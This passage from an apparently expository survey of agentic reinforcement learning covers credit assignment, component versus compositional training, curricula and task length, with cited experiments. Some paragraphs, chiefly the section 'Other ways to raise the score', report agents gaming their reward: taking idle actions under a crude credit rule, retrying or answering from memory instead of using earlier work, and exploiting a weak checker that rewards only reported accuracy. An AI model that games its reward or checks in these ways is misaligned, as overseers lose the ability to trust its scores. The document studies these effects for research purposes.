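A critic, as in PPO, can help assign credit to each step separately by predicting the final score from each point in the attempt. In the running example, a perfect critic would predict 0.4 before the choice and 0.6 once the agent had saved the file. The difference, +0.2, is the correct advantage for saving the file, even if the agent later fails for another reason.

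*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a critic to train a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. GRPO with the same reward and computing budget scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, while the run with the critic had reached 56.2% by step 10. This is weak evidence that the critic was better, because the difference at step 10 is only four tasks and repeated evaluations of one model varied by about three tasks.

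Chen and colleagues got the opposite result on shorter tasks. Their version with a critic completed 50.8% of AppWorld's standard test tasks, compared with 58.0% for GRPO and 71.3% for their own group-based method. A poor critic can add noise to the advantages, as one that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch did in 30 of the 58 steps they logged. In their experiments with a smaller model, getting the critic to predict well sooner didn't raise the reward.

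Another approach compares attempts that pass through the same state. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) merges the attempts at a task into a single map. Each point on the map is a state that at least one attempt reached, and each link is an action with its observed frequency. Success has a value of 1 and failure 0. The method solves linear equations that set the value of every other state to the average value of the states that follow it. An action's credit is the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the state where the agent took it.

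Suppose eight attempts at the running example go as follows:

- Two save the test file at once and later fail.
- Three inspect the data, then save the file, and later succeed.
- Three inspect the data, don't save the file, and later fail.

Judged by their own results, saving at once has a value of 0 (no successes in two attempts) and inspecting first has a value of 0.5 (three in six). But five attempts reached the state with a saved file, and three of them succeeded, so that state has a value of 0.6. Saving at once leads straight there, so its value is also 0.6. Inspecting first leads there only half the time, so its value is 0.3. The starting state has a value of 0.375, which gives saving at once a credit of +0.225 and inspecting first a credit of −0.075. The merged map reverses the ranking. (The actual method also discounts values by 2% per step and rescales the credits.)

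Ren and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a limit of 50 steps. The success rate was 76.6% with credit for the whole attempt alone, 95.3% with credit for steps alone, and 96.1% with both. A version that compared attempts at shared states, but judged each visit only by its own attempt's result, reached 93.0%. So most of the gain came from comparing actions within a state, and the linear equations added about three points.

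The method depends on attempts reaching the same states, which becomes less likely in long tasks where agents write their own code and files. Merging can also mislead, even when the files on disk are identical. If the agent learned something from inspecting the data and used it later, the three successes overstate the value of saving immediately.

Step-level credit can be wrong as well. Wang and colleagues describe two successful attempts at an online purchase that made the same correct click. One finished in 8 steps, and the other browsed extra pages and took 23. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares shared states and favors quick successes, gave the click a credit of +3.33 in the first attempt and −1.51 in the second. *AdaStep* reduces such errors by multiplying step-level credit by a weight:

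w = variance between actions / (variance between actions + variance within actions)

The variance between actions measures how much the expected score depends on the choice, and the variance within actions measures how much scores vary after the same choice. For the decision to save the test file, w is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20), or 1/6, when the later stages are strong and about 1/96 when they are weak. Using w reduces the damage from noise but can't recover the lost signal.

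*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a step more directly. A language model picks a possibly decisive segment of a successful attempt. The system then restores the states before and after that segment, lets the agent continue several times from each, and credits the segment with any increase in the success rate. For two small models, average performance over three benchmarks was 9.9% and 7.1% higher, in relative terms, than with GRPO. Zhang argues that restored-state comparisons can identify a step's causal effect, whereas critics and judges provide only proxies unless they are calibrated against such comparisons.

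Weak later stages remain a problem even when states are restored. In the running example, getting a difference of two standard errors would take about 48 continuations from each state at the higher success rates and about 950 at the lower ones.

Assigning credit more finely doesn't always help. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran a controlled comparison of search agents, in which a plain outcome reward beat three step-level methods in three of five settings. The agents made at most four tool calls, so there were few steps to divide credit among. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GiGPO raised ALFWorld success from 80.5% to 92.7% for one model but made no difference for a smaller one.

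A crude rule for assigning credit can make training worse. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tested a rule that gave credit to every step unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to take more idle actions, such as looking around, and its success rate was 11.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO.

### Other ways to raise the score

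The policy gradient reinforces any behavior that raises the final score, and saving the file is only one way to do that. Suppose an agent never saves the file and succeeds on 20% of its tries, but can tell when it has failed. If it learns to start over up to three times, its success rate rises to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), almost the same as if it had saved the file and tried once.

Some of the gains in real training may have a similar explanation. Yang and colleagues' agent averaged 94 turns per task after reinforcement learning, up from 31 before. They say the averages don't show whether the extra turns were productive. In another of their runs, turns increased because faulty summaries led agents to repeat finished work. Chen and colleagues' agent gave up after a failed call about a third as often as it did before training, so its higher score reflects persistence as well as better early choices.

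Redoing work can also remove the incentive to save the file. If the agent learns to split the data again at stage 3, retrain the model and evaluate it properly, it may succeed just as often without the file. Saving then has no advantage, and training stops reinforcing it. The higher success rate isn't evidence that the agent uses what it saved.

An agent may also succeed without using what its earlier steps produced. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions had supporting documents missing from the search collection. Their outcome-trained agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. It got 866 of them right in some attempts and wrong in others, so the update reinforced searches that could not have found those documents. In a separate test, the agent found 37.2% of the supporting documents after training, down from 41.7% before.

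A weak check can reverse the effect on the early choice. If the checker rewards only the reported accuracy, and making a second data split earns more reward than using the saved file, training can discourage saving the file in the first place.

A more direct test of coherence would change only the saved file. An experimenter could restore an attempt just before stage 3, run it several times with the file and several times without it, and compare the success rates and the rows the agent uses for evaluation.

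## Experiments that compare training on parts with training on combinations

A clean comparison of component training with whole-task training would train one copy of a model on separate parts and another copy on tasks that join the same parts, with everything else equal. He et al., who derived the coverage bound, ran an experiment close to this design.

### Single operations and sequences of operations

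The tasks use five ways of storing data, such as ordered lists and search trees. In an atomic task (a single operation), the model might get the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a compound task, it might then have to delete the number at position 0, insert 5 at position 1, and give only the final state, [2, 5, 4, 3]. The tasks involve no tools or files, so the only artifact is the current state of the list, which the model has to carry from one operation to the next in its own reasoning.

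Both copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with GRPO for 30 steps, making five attempts at each of 128 tasks per step. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training structures had 5 to 10 elements, and each compound task had as many operations as its structure had elements. Test structures had up to 30 elements.

He and colleagues ran the comparison at three levels:

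- **One repeated skill.** Every operation is an insertion.
- **Mixed skills.** Insertions and deletions come in random order, so the model has to switch between them.
- **Branches that merge.** The model splits a list of numbers into halves until each piece holds one number. It then works out statistics for each piece, such as the largest sum of neighboring numbers, from the statistics of its two halves. While it works on one half, it has to keep the results for the other.

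| Level | Compound tasks after atomic training | Compound tasks after compound training | Atomic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated skill | Marginal gain | Clear gain | Both kinds of training help |
| Mixed skills | Little or no gain | Clear gain | Both kinds of training do about equally well |
| Branches that merge | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero as length grows | Much higher accuracy, but a sharp fall as length grows | Near-perfect throughout |

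Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern with mixed skills. He et al. also sorted the mixed problems by how often they switched between insertion and deletion. The model with atomic training performed about the same as the untrained one regardless of the number of switches.

Both copies trained for the same number of steps and made 19,200 attempts each (30 × 128 × 5), but the compound copy practiced about 144,000 operations while the atomic copy practiced 19,200. The extra practice is probably not the main reason for the gap, because with mixed skills the two copies ended up about equally good at single operations.

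The result for merging branches is close to a comparison between training and no training. The untrained model was already near-perfect on the atomic tasks at this level, and GRPO gets no training signal from a task when all five attempts succeed. At 98% accuracy, that would happen on about 90% of the tasks, so the copy trained on atomic tasks can have changed very little. The result still matters to developers because a model that has mastered the parts gets almost no signal from more training on them but can still learn from its failures on the combined task.

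Only the final answers counted in these tests. In preliminary trials, asking the model to report each intermediate state had lowered its accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether the atomic copy lost track of the list or made more mistakes in the operations when they came in a sequence.

Experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that compound training, which gives a model practice at carrying a state forward, doesn't make up for a missing skill. A model that had learned to build search trees from single numbers gained little on trees that sort points by two coordinates, while training directly on the harder trees helped much more. The gain was also modest when the tree problem was rewritten as a story about patients booking appointments.

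A small pilot made the comparison for tool use on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test in which a model turns a user's request into function calls. The pilot trained one copy of the model on 300 requests that need a single call and another on 300 that need several. On 300 test requests, training on single calls again generalized poorly to requests that need several calls, while training on several calls worked for both kinds.

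But the calls in these requests do not have to depend on one another. In one example, the user wants the weather in several cities. The model also writes all its calls in one answer, without seeing any results. The pilot therefore tests whether a model learns to issue a complete set of calls, but provides little evidence about whether an agent uses the output of one call correctly in the next.

### Where models trained on single functions go wrong

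In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing why training on parts falls short. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing repeated characters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does by having it write out its reasoning with the definition in view, then training it on its correct answers with the definition removed. After this stage, the model could apply a function from its name alone.

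Yuan and colleagues then trained three copies of this model with reinforcement learning, rewarding the correct final string. One copy trained on single functions, one on pairs (apply func_16, then apply func_15 to the result), and one on a mixture of the two. The researchers had divided the functions into two sets, and they used one for this training and tested the models on combinations of functions from the other.

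The copy that trained on single functions solved about 90% of them. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%, and almost no chains of three or more. The copy that trained on pairs solved 64% of pairs. Training on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although training never included chains of either length.

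Yuan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to chains of three functions. In more than half of its answers, the copy trained on single functions ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function. In over a third, it misread how the functions fit together. The copy trained on pairs never ignored the combination. It solved 28.1% of the problems, and its most common failure was a mistake inside one of the functions.

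So the two copies differed mainly in how they handled the connections, which fits the argument for whole-task training. But the failure was crude. All the earlier fine-tuning had used problems with one function, and the model may simply have learned to look for only one. An agent with broader training would be unlikely to overlook half of its instructions, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to such agents.

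Training on pairs also didn't make the model equally reliable at every length. A success rate of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function. At that rate, the model would solve 51% of chains of three and 41% of chains of four, well above the 30% and 15% it achieved.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found in *OMEGA* that skills learned separately combined poorly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on mathematics problems that each required one method, then tested them on problems that required two. For example, the models trained on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, and the test was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The models improved notably on harder problems of the kinds used in training, but their gains on the combined problems were limited.

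*OMEGA* excludes problems that a model can solve by running one method after the other. Its combined problems require merging two methods into a new one, which is a different ability from carrying a result from one step to the next. In this test, the models trained only on separate skills, so the weak result may partly reflect how hard the combined problems are. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly because nothing in their training rewarded combining skills.

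### Why imitating combined tasks was not enough

He and colleagues tested whether a model could also learn combined tasks by imitation, as it should if combined tasks were all that mattered. They trained it on mixed insertions and deletions, using worked solutions that a program filled in from templates. The model did well on problems of the length it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where the model trained with reinforcement learning held up better. Every worked solution followed a fixed script, so more varied ones might have made imitation work better.

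Yuan and colleagues avoided scripts by using rejection fine-tuning, in which a model attempts problems and then imitates its correct attempts. They repeated this for several rounds on the same pairs. The model reached 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

A later experiment suggests one reason. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, so they could check every step it wrote. Under reinforcement learning, the model began to merge several rules into one valid larger step, and then reused these steps on new problems. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. An attempt can contain an invalid step and still end in the right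 answer, and rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy that step. Reinforcement learning can also reward an invalid step when the answer is right, but it makes the same step less likely whenever it leads to failure.

In these experiments, the benefit came from using reinforcement learning on combined tasks. Yuan and colleagues' copy trained with reinforcement learning on single functions did poorly on chains of three, and so did their copy trained with rejection fine-tuning on pairs.

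Some of what the successful copy learned transferred to another task. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They compared models that had learned the basics of Countdown by imitation but had no reinforcement learning on it. On puzzles with three numbers, the model without any reinforcement learning solved about 17%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning that included pairs raised it to 35%. A model that had practiced pairs of string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

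### What the model must be able to do first

Yuan and colleagues included no combined problems in their model's fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning still taught it to combine functions. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got the opposite result in *Select and Improve* and describe the two results as in tension.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used problems in arithmetic on eleven numbers, each renamed with an arbitrary symbol. A single problem has two to five steps. A combined problem joins several shorter ones, of one or two steps each, so that the answer to one part appears in the next. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on single problems only and another on single problems plus some two-part problems. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially,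 while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned the skills that each part required.

Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with combinations of two parts, the easiest kind, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three or more. If a model solves such a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. The failure might mean that reinforcement learning can't create the ability to combine problems, or only that training began with problems that were too hard. Reinforcement learning on two-part problems, starting from the version of the model that had not been trained on any, would help to distinguish these explanations.

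Yuan and colleagues also used a model about five times as large. Nested functions are common in the code that such models learn from, whereas a format in which "Part 2" uses a symbol to refer to the answer to "Part 1" may have been less familiar.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the data for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the string functions from Yuan and colleagues. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on chains of three functions. They then trained copies of it with 300 steps of reinforcement learning, either on chains of three or on single functions and other single elements of the task. They tested the copies on chains of four that neither stage had included.

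| Study | Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs | Chains of three | From 5% to about 30% |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Three to five parts | Three to five parts | No improvement |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single and two-part problems | Three to five parts | Three to five parts | Substantial improvement |
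| Kong and colleagues | Chains of three | Single elements | Chains of four | From 4.8% to 14.8% |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of three | Chains of three | Chains of four | From 4.8% to 42.6% |

In this case, training on single elements raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the same number of steps on chains raised it by almost 38. Fine-tuning had already included chains for both copies, so the difference can't come from one copy having had no training on combined problems.

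Kong and colleagues then removed eight of the functions from the reinforcement learning data, along with every chain that contained them, and the model's accuracy on chains with those functions fell. Adding the functions back as single exercises did little for the longer chains, while adding back chains that contained them restored much of the loss. The model apparently had to practice each function in combination with others, since what it learned from combining other functions did not fully extend to those it had practiced alone.

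Kong and colleagues also varied which earlier results a function uses in some of their chains. The third function might take only the output of the first, or the outputs of the first and second together. Of all these puzzles, these chains most resemble the running example, where the agent creates a test file at stage 1 and needs it again at stage 3. When Kong and colleagues removed one such pattern from reinforcement learning, accuracy dropped on chains that needed it. Training on chains with that pattern largely restored accuracy, and short chains restored it better than long ones.

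The fine-tuning data also affected accuracy after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on new chains of three was 55% when the fine-tuning data covered all the functions and 36% when it left out four. It was highest when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used entirely different combinations, and lowest when reinforcement learning only repeated combinations from fine-tuning.

Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly found that new strategies appeared only if the earlier training had organized the basic rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress. They also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found within 16 attempts short solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024.

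One possible explanation for these results is that reinforcement learning can strengthen a way of combining skills that a model already uses occasionally, but works poorly when the model never succeeds. Explicit examples of combined tasks can get a model to occasional success, and so can easier combinations, such as Yuan and colleagues' pairs. Current agents have seen a great deal of multi-step work before any reinforcement learning, so they are unlikely to lack combined examples altogether. They could still lack a particular connection, such as returning to a file from many steps earlier.

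### Combined tasks are also harder tasks

A combined task is also harder than its parts, so training on it might help for that reason alone, without teaching anything specific about how the parts connect.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one version of their model to solve for an unknown number by working backward from the result, using problems of two to five steps. It then solved 38.9% of such problems with six to nine steps. Further reinforcement learning on the short problems lowered this to 25.6%, while reinforcement learning on the long ones raised it to 96.0%. Training on the long problems produced this gain even though they repeat the same kind of step and introduce no new connection between skills.

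In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used combined problems to make training harder. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 12,000 mathematics problems, it solved more than half of them on all eight attempts within 50 steps. That share later settled at about 75%, which left only about 3,000 problems from which the model could learn with GRPO.

Xu and colleagues joined the same problems in pairs to get more use out of them. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 7, and the second problem contains the number 1. In the combined problem, X stands for the first answer, Y replaces the 1, and Y is defined as 6 less than X. The model must now solve the first problem to find the number missing from the second. Joining problems this way cut the share that another model always solved from 81.5% to 41.4%.

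Xu and colleagues then tested the trained models on ordinary competition problems. The 4B model averaged 16.6% on four mathematics tests after training on the original problems and 18.8% after training on the same number of combined ones. The best of four other methods for producing or adapting training problems reached 17.6%. A curriculum that moved from single problems to pairs and then to groups of three raised the average to 26.3%. For a 30B model, training on pairs raised the average from 15.5% to 30.1%.

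The gains on ordinary problems support one half of He and colleagues' finding, that training on combinations carries over to the parts. They are weak evidence that the model learned anything about connecting one problem to another, because the link between the two problems is an artificial sum and the tests don't require the model to use one problem's answer in another. Training on harder problems that left fewer groups with identical scores might have produced similar gains.

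Xu and colleagues also report a result that goes against the other half of the finding. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems. The training raised accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and by 6.6 points on combined ones. If a combined problem were two independent problems of that difficulty, a gain of 2.3 points on each could raise accuracy on the pair by at most 4.6 points. So reinforcement learning on single problems seems to have improved the model's handling of combined ones, perhaps because an ordinary mathematics problem already takes several dependent steps.

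In this respect, the stages of an agent's task are more like mathematics problems than single insertions. Writing an evaluation script, for example, requires keeping variables, file names and earlier decisions consistent across many lines of code. An agent could learn much about consistency from practicing that stage alone, so the experiments with very small parts may exaggerate how much component training fails to teach.

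### Agents that work across several services

The experiments described so far used puzzles that a model solves in a single answer. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with agents that use tools. They built simulated services, such as a booking site or a calendar, and generated tasks that require one service or several. In one task, the agent books a flight and a hotel, then reserves a restaurant that suits the arrival time, the hotel's location and the user's preferences.

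Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 800 example transcripts of tasks with one service. From this checkpoint, one copy had reinforcement learning on single-service tasks and the other on cross-service tasks. They then examined the agents' runs using three measures:

- **Output reuse** is the share of cases in which the agent correctly uses something an earlier service returned, such as a booking number or an amount, in a later operation on another service.
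- **Later-step success** is the share in which the agent completes an operation that has to come after earlier steps. Calling the right tool or announcing success is not enough, because the operation must produce the required change.
- **Joint success** is the share in which every service ends in the right state and every constraint on the task holds at the same time.

The paper defines its measures without giving a sample size. The counts in this table are inferred from its percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers out of 60.

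| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Single-service training | Cross-service training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reuse | 8.3% (5 of 60) | 1.7% (1 of 60) | 11.7% (7 of 60) |
| Later-step success | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 28.3% (17 of 60) | 33.3% (20 of 60) |
| Joint success | 1.7% (1 of 60) | 0.0% (0 of 60) | 8.3% (5 of 60) |

Output reuse measures artifact consistency almost directly. After single-service training, the agent completed more of the later operations than before but correctly reused earlier outputs less often. This would happen if the training taught it to keep working without teaching it to carry information between services.

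But the numbers are very small. If each agent faced 60 cases, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between the two kinds of training in both output reuse and joint success. For later-step success the p-value is about 0.7, so that difference could easily be chance. The tests also aren't independent evidence, because, as Yu and colleagues point out, one failure late in a task can lower all three measures. An agent that never reaches the later operation also fails on output reuse, even if it would have used the right value.

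On standard benchmarks, the cross-service agent did modestly better than the single-service agent. It passed 20.0% of the 195 tasks in Claw-Eval, a test of general assistance, compared with 15.4% for the single-service agent. On DeepPlanning, which tests shopping under constraints, the scores were 7.5% and 6.7%. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, they were 11.5% and 8.8%, but the model had already scored 11.5% before any of this training.

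Task length may account for some of the difference, since the cross-service agent practiced longer tasks as well as connections between services. In the fine-tuning data, tasks with one or two services take about 5 turns on average, while those with three or more take about 9 turns within one line of business and 13 across several.

Unlike a plain outcome reward, the reward also gave partial credit. An agent earned up to 0.85 points based on the share of checks its work passed, and up to 0.15 more for completing the whole task, partly depending on speed. An agent that passed nine of ten equally weighted checks could therefore earn 0.765 points for a task it had failed. Any advantage of cross-service training in this experiment therefore comes from the joined tasks, not from rewarding only complete success.

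Yu and colleagues also tested whether agents learned to coordinate services in general or only in the combinations they had practiced. They used 150 tasks with pairs of services that had appeared together in training and 150 with new pairs of familiar services. The trained 8B model's success rate was 28 points higher than the untrained model's on the practiced pairs and 16 points higher on the new ones. More than half of the gain therefore carried over to new pairs, although some of it must come from better use of each service separately. The 4B and 8B models also improved on tasks whose reference solutions needed 24 to 28 tool calls, although no training task had needed more than 14. The score for these tasks was the share of checks passed, so it doesn't show how many the agents completed.

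The full training program was a curriculum. After fine-tuning on single services, the agent moved to tasks with two services, then three or more in one line of business, then several lines of business, and finally tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing information. When tasks with three services were introduced, the 8B agent used more of the required tools but left fewer of the services in the right final state. The final states improved only in the later stages.

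To test the effect of task order, Yu and colleagues trained another copy on a random mixture of the same kinds of multi-service tasks. Neither copy trained on the last stage, which included user questions. After about 240 GPU-hours each, the curriculum agent had the higher success rate at every level of a 180-task test. It had also completed more attempts, because its early tasks were short and took less computing time. But the two runs used different batch sizes and other settings, and Yu and colleagues say they can't attribute the gain to task order alone.

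## When shorter tasks or partial credit train better than the whole task

In a curriculum like the one in *CrossEnv*, the agent practices easier tasks before it attempts the hardest ones. One reason is that a long task gives the agent more chances to fail before it earns any reward, and makes that reward a weaker signal about early decisions. If these problems are severe, an agent may learn to connect stages better from shorter tasks, or from partial credit for unfinished ones, than from whole tasks.

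### Changing only the number of steps

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of length by building tasks that require the same decision rules and reasoning but differ in how many actions a solution takes. In Sudoku, for example, a puzzle with more empty cells takes more moves. The other tasks were web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles to free a trapped car. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the study.

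Training on the longer tasks was severely unstable, which Kim and colleagues attribute to exploration and credit assignment. The agent rarely found a complete solution, and a failure gave little indication of which moves had caused it. According to labindex, training also eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the tasks again, which supports the claim that length itself caused the instability.

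*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested two remedies. One lets the agent combine several moves into a single action, such as filling three cells in one turn. The other divides the goal into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block of the Sudoku grid, which the trainer can reward separately. Both made training more stable and improved performance. The trained models also handled longer tasks than those they were trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. In an example from WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45.

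Better accuracy on each move would explain much of this. If errors are independent, an agent with 95% accuracy per move solves 28% of 25-move puzzles and 10% of 45-move puzzles. At 98%, it solves 60% and 40%. Training on the shorter puzzles could therefore quadruple success on the longer ones without teaching the agent anything specific to length.

Some of the damage from long tasks may come from the way GRPO assigns credit. In the Sudoku experiments of *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), an agent trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns, while one trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the shortest solution.

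Kim and colleagues' results are evidence against long sequences of small decisions, but weaker evidence against whole-task training, because an agent that bundles its moves still has to finish the whole puzzle. In the running example, bundling would mean writing one script that splits the data, trains the model and evaluates it. The test rows then stay in the program's memory, so the agent never has to find the right file at a later stage. Removing a connection between stages this way is often good engineering, but it doesn't teach the agent to handle the connections that remain.

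Staying coherent is also unusually easy in Sudoku and Rush Hour, because the board always shows the result of every earlier move and there is no older copy for the agent to use by mistake. WisPaper adds that the agents generalized across lengths but struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique not covered in their training.

More data may not be enough to make up for a long task. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of several simulated robot environments, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of four standard methods mastered all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest one, which involved moving a set of cubes. Much larger networks weren't enough either, while methods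 that shortened the horizon did considerably better. But Park and colleagues trace part of the problem to methods that estimate the value of one step from an estimate for a later step, so errors build up along the chain. GRPO doesn't have that particular problem because it uses the final score directly.

### Why practice on four steps may not prepare a model for eight

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training on short tasks transferred badly. The agent performs 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns, and later operations use the tables that earlier ones produced. At each step, the agent sees all the tables so far and two possible operations, and must choose the right one and write the command for it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to imitate correct choices.

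After training on 4-step tasks, the model completed all 20 of its 4-step test tasks, but it did much worse on longer ones unless the researchers hid the contents of the tables it didn't need:

| Training tasks | What the model saw in the test | 8-step tasks completed | 16-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | All tables | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 steps | Only the table needed next | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
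| Same length as the test | All tables | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Nie and colleagues also tested individual choices from the fifth step onward, starting each time from a correct state. On 16-step tasks with all tables visible, the model chose correctly 50.4% of the time, about chance for a choice between two operations. With the other tables hidden, it chose correctly 98.3% of the time. So the model could still perform the operations, but it could not identify the right one when older tables were visible.

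Hiding the other tables also gives the model a hint, because the table that stays visible is the one the correct operation uses. To test the hint alone, the researchers named the relevant table while leaving all the tables visible. This helped, but less than hiding the other tables did.

Training on full-length tasks did not protect the model from a change in which tables it was shown. Three copies of the model were trained on 16-step tasks with the irrelevant tables hidden. Each completed all 50 test tasks when those tables were still hidden, but none when all the tables were visible.

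These findings are compatible with horizon generalization, because the two studies differ in how they train the model and in what a longer task adds. Nie and colleagues supplied the correct action at every step, so the model never had to discover a solution or work out which action led to success. Long tasks therefore had none of the drawbacks that Kim and colleagues measured. The training sets also each contained 800 actions, from either 200 4-step tasks or 50 16-step tasks.

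After 15 correct moves, a Sudoku puzzle with 45 empty cells becomes one with 30, which the model has practiced. In the table tasks, the agent instead moves further from its training with each step, and from the fifth step on it sees more tables than any 4-step example contained. In terms of the coverage bound, short Sudoku puzzles cover most of the contexts in a long one, while short table tasks leave out most of the contexts in a 16-step task.

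The longer table tasks increase both the number of steps and the amount of text the model must attend to, but a harness can add steps without adding to that text. *Reasoning Cache* does this by having the model alternate between writing out its reasoning and summarizing it, so the model never has to work from the full history. Models trained this way on short attempts continued to improve at lengths about ten times greater. Without such support, transfer to longer tasks can fail even in simple settings. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to find shortest paths, and the models handled new maps but consistently failed on longer problems.

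### Adding one connection at a time

Lengthening tasks gradually can combine the stability of short tasks with practice at connecting them. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) does this with school mathematics problems, chained so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that, and the $5 still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter. The reward depends only on the last answer.

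Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap with this formula:

s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

Here s_j is the chance that everything is still correct after problem j, and p is the accuracy on a single problem. The last factor, σ_j, is the reliability of everything a chain requires beyond solving its problems, such as remembering an earlier answer and putting it in the right place. For pairs, σ is about 0.51 (35.1 divided by 68.5). Some of that loss may instead occur because a substituted number can make the second problem harder.

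Training began with 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. The table shows accuracy at three lengths.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | After training only on shorter chains | After training that included this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems did little to improve performance on pairs, while training on the first linked problems added 17 points. But most of the improvement on chains of five came before the model had trained on any chains that long. The model needed practice carrying an answer from one problem to the next, but it could get most of that practice from chains shorter than those in the test.

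The order of training also mattered. Training only on chains of five did not improve performance on long chains, and neither did training on a random mixture of all five lengths with the same amount of computation. The curriculum's advantage persisted when each model had up to 128 attempts at a problem, so the training probably did more than raise the success rate on problems the model could already solve occasionally.

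Motwani and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need exponentially fewer samples than training at full length. If a model gets each link in a chain right half the time, it completes a 20-link chain about once in a million attempts, and it learns nothing from an outcome reward until it does. But if training has already raised its success rate on the first 19 links together to 90%, it completes all 20 in 45% of attempts. If each earlier stage of the curriculum went equally well, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of links, whereas in full-length training it doubles with each added link.

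The savings depend on the agent mastering each length before moving on. The model in the experiment didn't do this, and after the whole curriculum it solved 58.5% of pairs and 9.8% of chains of five. The problems in each chain are also all connected in the same way, by carrying a number to the next problem. An agent that has learned to pass a file from stage 1 to stage 2 may still need separate practice at finding it again at stage 3.

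### Longer attempts at the same task

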